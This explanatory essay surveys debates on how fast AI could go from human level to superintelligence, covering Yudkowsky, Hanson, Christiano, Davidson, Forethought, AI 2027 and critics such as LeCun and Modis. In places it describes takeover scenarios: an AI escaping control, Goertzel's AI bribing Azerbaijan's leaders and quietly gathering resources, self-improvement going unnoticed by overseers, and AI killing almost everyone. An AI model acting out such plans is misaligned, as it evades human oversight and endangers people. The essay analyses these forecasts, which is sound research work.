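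How much a three-month lead matters also depends on how fast AI improves. If AI capability doubles every year, a project three months ahead is about 19 per cent more capable than its rival. If capability doubles every week, it is about 8,000 times more capable. Hanson recognised this in 2008, when he wrote that Yudkowsky's scenario depended on an AI improving much faster than rival teams could catch up. Leads have been short since then, but progress has been relatively slow, so this record can't rule out a local takeoff if self-improvement becomes much faster.

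### What the two men have said since

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in June 2011, on stage at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and in 2017, over AlphaGo Zero. This program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, because a program with a fairly simple architecture played better without the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries. Hanson replied in *What Evidence in AlphaGo Zero?* (2017) that success in one narrow game revealed little about how general AI would develop.

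Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own position was. This is a reasonable comment on how much developers achieved with general learning methods, but it is hard to reconcile with how easily AI projects have copied one another. Hanson was still unconvinced in 2019, when he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more later.

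In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main fictional scenario still follows a single AI, built by a single company, that escapes human control and eventually takes over the world. But this AI does its early thinking on 200,000 specialised chips, which is far more computing power than the desktop computer in Yudkowsky's 2008 guess.

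## Can a takeoff be gradual and still be fast?

A takeoff can be gradual, with each AI system only slightly better than the one before, and still take AI from the human level to far beyond it within a few years. Several people who doubt that AI will leap ahead overnight expect something like this and think it would leave society little time, including the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Paul Christiano and the forecaster Tom Davidson. The scenario *AI 2027* presents a similar view.

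### Goertzel's "semi-hard" takeoff

In *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), Goertzel describes an AI that needs a few years to go from slightly below human intelligence to far above it. He had already argued, with Richard Loosemore, that an intelligence explosion was probable. But he thought it very unlikely that one would happen in five minutes, because somebody watching the AI would probably notice if it started ordering hardware or using the network in unusual ways.

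Goertzel also thought a human-level AI would have no reason to hurry. Seizing power alone would be too risky until it was massively superhuman, so it would make money first. In his example, an AI trades futures and makes enough to buy off the leaders of Azerbaijan. The country grows rich on software, patents and trading, builds ordinary defences and threatens nobody, while the AI pays people to work for it and keeps improving itself. Goertzel doubted that the United States would risk a world war to stop a peaceful country from getting rich. He added that the AI might not need a plan, because governments and companies would push hard to use any system that brought them money or prestige.

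One reader disputed the claim that people would notice. Large AI systems often run for months, including at night when their developers are at home. A graph of memory use looks much the same whether a program is redesigning itself or deleting old files. People who expect to profit from a system may also decide not to switch it off. Another reader thought self-improvement would be slow because a program can't gain information by rewriting itself, so it has to acquire hardware or learn from the world. This is only partly convincing, since AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games. But unlike most of the world, Go has simple rules that a computer can simulate perfectly.

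Goertzel explains why an AI near the human level would need people's help, but his argument doesn't establish how long that stage would last, which depends on how hard the AI is to improve. His figures vary, since he also mentions five years from toddler level to human level and five more to superhuman.

### Christiano: a slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the source of the test based on four-year and one-year doublings of world output, also argues that because developers compete, somebody will probably be able to build a slightly worse AI before anyone can build a very powerful one. If the very powerful AI would transform the world, the slightly worse one should transform it almost as much. Economic growth would then rise from 3 per cent a year to 30 per cent before it reached 3,000 per cent, and the more powerful AI would arrive in a world that was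 already changing very quickly.

Christiano expects investors to build the weaker system first because it would pay. If a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending $5 billion on an AI that could only transform the world, since its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. A company that waits for the decisive breakthrough loses these profits to its rivals.

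Christiano also had to explain why humans so suddenly outdid chimpanzees, which was one of Yudkowsky's main reasons to expect a jump. He answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so the ability to develop technology could stay near zero and then rise sharply as a side effect of other changes. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so he expects it to improve more smoothly. He similarly argued that there will be AI that is mediocre at improving itself before there is AI that is great at it.

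Even so, Christiano was far from certain. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In the September 2021 exchange that Yudkowsky and Christiano later published, Yudkowsky went through the essay and disputed its forecast. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He saw no reason to expect a boom first, because he thought laws and bureaucracy held the economy back more than a lack of technology did. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, for example, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. Open borders and more house-building would raise output a great deal without any AI, but governments didn't allow them. On this view, weaker AIs have little effect on the economy, and the first to have a huge effect is one that can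 bypass human institutions altogether.

Yudkowsky also argued that a slightly worse design can have a much smaller effect. As examples, he said that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly 80 per cent slower than the successful one. Chimpanzees, he added, have most of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon.

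These examples only weakly challenge Christiano's argument, because it applies to crowded and well-funded fields. Few people were working on digital currencies or aeroplanes before those breakthroughs, and the gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans arose without any investment. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had assumed AI would resemble a competitive industry. AI has since become one, and companies earn billions of dollars a year from systems that couldn't take over the world. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this, writing that somebody might make a lot of money from a superhuman translator for six months without coming close to doubling world output.

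His argument about chimpanzees was stronger. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest change to an ape's brain produced a mind that could build nuclear reactors, so there are designs in which a small change adds a great deal of ability, and AI developers might find one. But he conceded that training by gradient descent might follow a smoother path than evolution did. He described GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", broader than an animal's at a similar stage but less deep.

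#### A sharp threshold with slow growth beyond it

Yudkowsky answered the point about self-improvement with his nuclear analogy, in which multiplication factors just below and just above 1 lead to completely different results. AI might therefore go from mediocre to great at improving itself in only a month.

The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, crossed such a threshold. But its multiplication factor rose only to about 1.0006, and its output doubled about every two minutes, slowly enough for people to shut it down by hand. An AI that approached the threshold gradually and only just crossed it would also speed up slowly at first, unless each round of improvement was extremely short.

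### Why they couldn't find a good test

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to bet on events that would show who was right, but they made similar predictions for most of the years before a takeoff. They disagreed most clearly about whether world output would double in four years before AI transformed everything. Christiano offered to bet on this, but Yudkowsky could win only once it was clear that there was no time left for four years of fast growth, and he thought he would then have little chance to use the winnings.

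Even a clear result might not have settled the argument. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows why with a simple case in which AI can do any work that people can. Suppose human output is one unit a year and AI output triples annually. World output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from one unit to three, taking the total from two to four. The takeoff just counts as slow, because the total had already roughly doubled over the previous four years as AI output rose from almost nothing to one unit. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced an eighth as much as people. Apart from ordinary human growth, world output would have grown by only about an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast even though AI output had grown just as steadily.

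In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky listed other events he thought were more likely in Christiano's view of the future than in his own. Average programmers might earn $10 million a year, or somebody might spend $10 trillion training a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, or $10 trillion training runs to happen until after the period of greatest danger. He suggested betting on $1 billion training runs, although he thought such bets would only slightly weaken one view or the other.

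Futurists also disagreed about what history could show. In a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger asked about the argument that innovations almost always have a small effect. He imagined an algorithm that could match human scientific reasoning without much computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and he couldn't see how the record of past inventions was relevant to it. The record gives some indication of how often people find such things, but it can't rule out such an algorithm.

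### The mathematics olympiad bet

They agreed on only one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the best school-age mathematicians have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the usual time limit. Yudkowsky said at least 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky didn't bet on that.

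They staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, a factor of two, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI did, Christiano would gain a factor of only about 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92 per cent and Yudkowsky 84 per cent.

Christiano at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He later set out the terms on the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. It would get no partial credit, and its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems or make a hundred attempts and report the best. On 12 July 2025, shortly before the contest, the market probability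 of a gold medal by the end of the year was still only 45 per cent.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported nine days later that Google DeepMind's system had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The contest's coordinators gave its proofs 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, but didn't check how the system worked. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also covers OpenAI's claim to have scored 35 with an experimental general-purpose language model. Three former medallists graded those answers for OpenAI, which didn't take part in the official assessment. Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to yes, according to a commenter on his original post.

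Yudkowsky therefore won the bet on gold, but neither system solved problem 6, so Christiano's more confident prediction held. It came closer to failing in 2024, when DeepMind's earlier system solved problem 6 but took days instead of hours. The hardest problem that year under Christiano's rule was also problem 3, because it was in combinatorics and problem 6 was in algebra. The system did not solve problem 3.

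#### What the result says about takeoff

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent. He thought such a result would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and less on the smooth scaling of machine learning.

But he gave good reasons not to read much into the bet. Few companies had invested in proving theorems by computer, so the bet couldn't test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. There was also hardly any earlier trend for an AI to break. He and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for only a few hours. The prediction of 16 per cent turned out better than the one of 8 per cent, but both men had considered gold unlikely.

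Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the 2025 problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team and rates olympiad problems, gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems that the AIs solved and 50 to the sixth. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. In May, Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30, so the gold medal was mainly evidence of greater reliability. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck, because he thought one of four contests would probably be easy enough for an AI to win gold without solving anything really hard.

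The bet gives Yudkowsky a little credit for expecting surprises, but it provides hardly any evidence about how suddenly AI will go from human-level to superhuman.

### Davidson's compute-centred model

Davidson tried to quantify the gradual view in a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report measures progress by "effective compute", computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed for a task doubles the effective compute developers get from the same chips. In this model, the length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective compute it takes to automate all cognitive tasks than to automate 20 per cent of them, and on how fast effective compute is growing.

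Davidson's central estimate for the gap was a factor of about 10,000 in effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, developers would cross the gap in four years, or in sixteen months if AI's help made growth three times as fast on average. Each task AI takes over frees human researchers to work on the others, so software and chips improve faster. Better AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips. These effects build up gradually in the model because AI is already doing a fifth of the work when the period begins.

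Davidson's median forecast covered about three years, and he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one a millimetre away, but the slope is too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

The size of the gap is the weakest part of the model. Nobody has measured how much computing it takes to automate a fifth of all cognitive work, let alone the rest. If effective compute grew tenfold a year without AI's help, developers could cross a gap of a factor of 100 in two years, but a factor of 100 million would take eight. Davidson therefore ran the model with a wide range of values. The results are probabilities that depend on his judgement about each input, and they assume that capability keeps rising with effective compute.

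### How strong is the software loop?

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson examined the software loop on its own in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assumed AI could do all the work of improving AI software while the number of chips stayed the same. Progress could then speed up or slow down, depending on whether AI improved at finding good ideas faster than those ideas became harder to find.

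This depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as capable if r is 2, and about 1.7 times as capable if r is 0.8. Capability therefore grows as cumulative effort to the power r.

Suppose the AI's research effort is proportional to its capability. Each doubling of capability requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the previous doubling did. But the AI is now twice as capable and does that work twice as fast. The length of each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore:

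2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for all later doublings too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 19 months | 98 months | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months | No limit |
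| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 weeks | 25 months | About 37 months in total |
| 2 | 0.71 | 5 days | 13 months | About 14 months in total |

When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's argument about ever-faster computers, though in reality some limit would prevent this. When r is below 1, capability still grows without end, but ever more slowly. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance falls as the AI improves if r is above 1, and rises if r is below 1.

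None of these cases involves a jump. The second doubling takes 4 months if r is 1 and about 3.6 months if r is 1.2, a difference that would be very hard to detect. The tenth doubling still takes 4 months if r is 1, but six weeks if r is 1.2. People could therefore watch AI improve smoothly for a year or more without knowing whether an explosion had begun.

#### What Forethought estimated

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Outcomes differ widely across that range. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress soon almost stops. At 3.6, if the first doubling took four months, all the doublings would fit into about ten months.

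They also estimated that software would improve 2 to 32 times faster once AI took over the research. They assumed that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before reaching its limits, and that returns would fall as it approached them. They concluded that there was about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would.

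There is little evidence about the value of r. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found returns a little below 1 for chess programs, but higher returns for some other kinds of software. Past researchers had more computing power every year, so it is hard to separate the effect of their ideas from the effect of better computers. Even a good estimate for the past might not apply to research that AIs do.

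#### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is the computing power that researchers need for experiments. AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it. Suppose half the time on a project goes to thinking and writing code, and the other half to waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks infinitely fast would finish the project only twice as quickly. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the AI's capability might therefore produce much less than twice as much useful research.

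Davidson replied to this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Better researchers can also choose more informative experiments, learn more from each one and test ideas on smaller models. These are good reasons to expect the bottleneck to limit progress less than it first appears. But an idea that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one, so researchers would still need some large experiments.

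A five-day doubling would also require either much shorter training runs or a way to improve an existing model. More chips, however, would speed everything up.

The calculation also treats r as constant, but a software explosion could be very large and still be short. If r were 1.2 for ten doublings and then fell below 1, software would become a thousand times as capable in about two years, and then its progress would slow.

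### *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean describe this kind of feedback in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, an imaginary American company called OpenBrain uses each AI system to help build the next. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human engineer. The company runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed.

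OpenBrain's algorithms then improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because the company still needs experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. In the scenario, this bottleneck slows progress but doesn't prevent a fast takeoff. By August 2027 the AI is better than the best humans at every part of AI research, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

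The takeoff in the story lasts about nine months, from superhuman coding to superintelligence. It counts as hard in the LessWrong glossary and moderate in Bostrom's scheme. It is probably fast by Christiano's test, because the world economy has no four-year doubling first. But each AI develops from the one before, and no single insight changes everything.

The title of AI 2027 misled some readers about when its authors expected AGI. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028 when the scenario came out.

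In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the measures they could quantify had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were roughly on schedule. For example, they had expected the best AI to score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score that summer was about 75 per cent. If everything continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, though the result they published was unfavourable to them.

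Their forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. In December 2025 they released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous model had. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because AI systems were completing longer tasks sooner than they had expected. Kokotajlo's median estimate for an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company was then around mid-2028, and Lifland's was around mid-2030.

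## What do those who expect no explosion say would prevent it?

Some people who expect no intelligence explosion think today's methods will never produce human-level AI. Others accept that machines will surpass people but expect progress to slow afterwards, or the world to absorb it gradually. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument for an explosion into numbered premises, which makes it easier to see which step each critic rejects.

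### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are roughly these:

1. People will create AI before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
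3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept all three of his premises and still expect a soft takeoff. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

He gives two arguments for the first premise. If the brain is a machine, engineers should eventually be able to copy it, and if blind evolution produced human intelligence, people who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster.

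The second premise requires an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thought machine learning would be extendible, because researchers could improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer.

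The third premise is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the latest machine after 49 generations is over 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Every machine designs a smarter one in both cases, so being able to do so doesn't guarantee an explosion.

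All three premises hold only if there are no "defeaters", which stop people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, as would a decision not to build AI+. Lack of ability isn't a defeater, so a critic who thinks smarter machines are too hard to design has to reject a premise.

Chalmers also lists reasons the premises themselves might be false. Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, people might be just short of being able to design anything smarter, or each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller one. An explosion in one ability, such as programming, might also leave other important abilities behind.

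### Will today's methods reach the human level?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, AMI Labs. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he thinks language models will not lead to that. He therefore rejects the first premise only for language models, the method most AI companies have spent their money on.

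One of his arguments compares the data that children and language models learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes per second to the brain:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun argues that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world. A large language model learns from text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A child learns how objects move and fall, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without special training, but robots still struggle to.

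Another of his arguments concerns errors. Language models produce an answer one word fragment at a time. If each fragment has a chance e of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of n fragments stays right with probability:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each fragment has a 0.1 per cent chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 fragments has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 fragments has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance.

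Recent progress has weakened the argument about errors much more than the one about data. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but newer models write out long chains of reasoning in which they often find a mistake and try again. Those that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematics olympiad produced five long proofs without a fatal error. Robots have made less progress, which fits LeCun's view of what text lacks. But developers now also train their leading models on images, and by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so the term "language model" fits them less and less well.

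LeCun wants to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. They would predict only what matters. For example, a system watching a road junction would need to predict where the cars will go, but not how every leaf on the trees will move.

Even if LeCun is right, his objection mostly affects when human-level AI arrives. It could also make the takeoff more sudden, because the data centres that companies build for language models would become a hardware overhang for any better method. LeCun doesn't expect a sudden takeoff, because he thinks machines will have to reach something like a cat's understanding of the world before a person's, and that each stage will take time.

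#### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the first premise more broadly in a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, responding to Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that to write this software, researchers must either understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought each of these unlikely by 2045.

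Their main reason was the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more complicated the next level of understanding becomes. Progress is therefore irregular and doesn't accelerate the way computer hardware does. They thought copying a brain wouldn't avoid the problem, because a diagram doesn't explain how the parts work together. A complete drawing of a bird's anatomy, for example, isn't enough to simulate its flight.

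Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen didn't appear to have read the book he was criticising. He also denied wanting to copy a brain without understanding it. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he said researchers need to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's functional modules connect, and can then use the same methods in AI.

Kurzweil responded to the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design must be fairly simple. The human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression, far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. The genome's small size shows that the instructions for growing a brain are short, but not that the resulting brain is easy to understand. The roundworm's genome is even shorter, and nobody has convincingly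 emulated its 302 neurons.

There is good evidence for something like a complexity brake. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips still improved quickly because the industry kept hiring researchers. Such a brake needn't stop progress if the supply of researchers grows fast enough, and AI that could do research would greatly increase that supply.

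AI Impacts found that the article gave too little support to judge whether progress would be too slow. Developers have since built systems that write software and prove difficult theorems without first working out how the brain does these things, which counts against the article's claim about building AI from scratch. They don't even understand in detail how their own trained networks work. Understanding has been less necessary than either Allen or Kurzweil supposed, but Allen's forecast was about 2045 and could still prove correct.

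### Could progress stop at the human level?

Few critics reject Chalmers's second premise, that human-level AI would lead to AI smarter than humans. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence, or if people could design minds as good as their own but no better.

A newer and more plausible version of the objection is that language models might level off near the ability of the best human writers, because they learn mostly from what people have written. AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit in Go by learning from its own games, and developers now use similar trial and error in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. But nobody can quickly check whether a plan for running a company is better than any a human would have made. In such fields, AI may stay close to the human level for longer.

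### Does each improvement get harder?

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle to designing ever more intelligent machines. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in essays published in 2014 that a mind twice as intelligent would probably be more than twice as hard to design.

Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and a team of researchers somehow builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can solve a design problem twice as hard as the team could, but because of the square, it can design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

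This calculation leaves out time. By the same rule, the team could only have designed a mind as intelligent as itself, so it could never have built the first AI. But a team that faces a harder problem can work on it for longer. Suppose instead that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work in total, and that an AI works at a rate proportional to its intelligence. Its intelligence then rises by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If it takes one year to go from 1 to 2, it reaches 10 after nine years and 100 after 99.

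Naam's assumption therefore rules out an explosion but still allows machines to become far more intelligent than people. It amounts to setting r, the returns to research, at ½. That is within Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence doesn't show whether Naam was right. He returned to the question in 2026 with data from AI laboratories.

Chalmers thinks returns might increase instead. His example is Alan Turing, who helped design the computer though his abilities were not enormously greater than those of an average person, who designs nothing of importance. The example probably exaggerates the effect of individual intelligence, because Turing relied on other people's mathematics and several teams built early computers at around the same time. Naam was right to compare an AI with a whole team, though an AI can become a team once its owner runs many copies.

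#### Curves that level off

The physicist Theodore Modis argues that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. An S-curve, such as the growth of rabbits on an island, rises faster and faster at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. In the simplest version, called the logistic curve, growth depends on the current size x and the ceiling L:

growth per year = kx(1 − x/L)

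At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth on a logistic curve is only 1 per cent slower than on an exponential curve. At 10 per cent it is 10 per cent slower, and halfway up it is half as fast. With slightly noisy data, the two curves are hard to tell apart until much of the growth has already happened.

In a 2002 paper, Modis combined several scholars' lists of the most important events since the Big Bang into 28 milestones. Kurzweil used this list as evidence that change was accelerating towards a singularity. Modis fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to the milestones and preferred the S-curve, which places the present near its midpoint. The next milestone as important as the internet should have come around 2008 on the exponential curve, but comes around 2033 on the S-curve.

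The result depends heavily on what counts as a milestone. Someone could choose the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 or the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but neither fits either date very well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson shares much of Kurzweil's ethical outlook, but in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) he is skeptical of Kurzweil's habit of finding exponential curves everywhere.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new technology to replace it. Steady progress in AI so far fits both an exponential curve and an S-curve, so it doesn't refute Modis. Forecasters can't infer much about takeoff speed from an S-curve unless they know where its ceiling is. If the ceiling is a million times higher than today's level, there is room for nearly twenty more doublings.

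#### Limits on hardware and training

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm and later studied the brain, gave two reasons in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 for doubting an explosion. He thought there were limits to how large and fast computers could become, so self-improving machines would only reach them a bit sooner. He also argued that intelligence comes largely from experience, and that somebody would have to train each machine in its own field.

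Chips do have limits. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that conventional processors could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, which is fewer than eight doublings. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics allow human-level intelligence with very little power. More chips and better software could also increase AI's abilities without more efficient hardware. Hawkins gives a good reason to reject infinite growth, but the main question is still how much faster progress could get when he says "a bit faster".

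His second point has fared worse, because developers don't have to train each copy of a model separately.

Anders Sandberg listed more things that might slow an explosion, including software complexity, limited communication between machines, the speed of light and a shortage of money. Goertzel and Richard Loosemore replied to these points in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They pointed out that AIs could exchange large parts of their memories directly, while people must put their thoughts into words. The speed of light matters little at first, since electronic signals travel around a million times faster than those in nerves. They also expected investors and governments to provide plenty of money once human-level AI was clearly possible.

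Their prediction about money has held up well, since investors have spent enormous sums before anyone agreed that human-level AI existed. They replied to the objection about software complexity that an AI as capable as its designers would understand its own design well enough to improve it. That reply has held up less well, since so far neither AI models nor their developers can rewrite a trained network by hand.

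### How much does intelligence help if experiments take time?

Sandberg also suggested that a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments to finish. It might choose much better experiments than a human scientist would, but a two-year drug trial would still take two years. This objection mainly concerns the words "soon after" in Chalmers's premises.

Luuk (2026) tries to measure the effect with a simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. A simulated researcher faces 100 hypotheses, some of which lead to progress, usually mixed with duds that never do. It can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, just as a physicist can't test a theory of the atomic nucleus before discovering atoms. Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the researcher is.

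Intelligence in the simulation is a single number, the chance that the researcher picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. Luuk sets this at 10 per cent for an ordinary researcher and 90 per cent for a superintelligent one. If a fraction p of the available hypotheses would lead to progress, a researcher with intelligence β picks a productive one with probability:

β + (1 − β)p

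If half the hypotheses are productive, the ordinary researcher succeeds 55 per cent of the time and the superintelligent one 95 per cent, so the second progresses 1.7 times as fast. If one in twenty is productive, the second progresses 6.2 times as fast. The advantage can never exceed nine times, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

Luuk ran each scenario 100 times. These are the average times until the researchers had made all the progress they could, in arbitrary units:

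| Scenario | Duds per real hypothesis | Time per test | Ordinary | Superintelligent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the knowledge already exists | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| The same, with duds | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital research, little existing knowledge | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Physical research, little existing knowledge | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |

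In the first scenario, intelligence makes little difference because even a random choice often succeeds. Adding duds raises the superintelligent researcher's advantage to 7.5 times, mostly by slowing down the ordinary researcher. The advantage is almost the same in the digital and physical scenarios, so it depends much more on the duds than on slow testing. But slow tests delay both researchers. The superintelligent researcher needs over ninety times as long for physical research as for digital research, which is about ten times as long as the ordinary researcher needs for digital research.

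Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, argues that this rules out a fast takeoff wherever an AI has to make discoveries in the physical world. He accepts that digital research could be much faster. This is a large exception, because much of the work of improving AI is writing code and testing it on computers, though training a major model can take months.

The nine-fold limit isn't evidence about real AI, because it depends on two numbers that Luuk chose. When he compared the superintelligent researcher with one that picked the best hypothesis only 0.9 per cent of the time, the superintelligent researcher's advantage in digital research rose to about 55 times. The model also counts only the time that tests take, so an AI in the model gains nothing from thinking a thousand times faster than a person.

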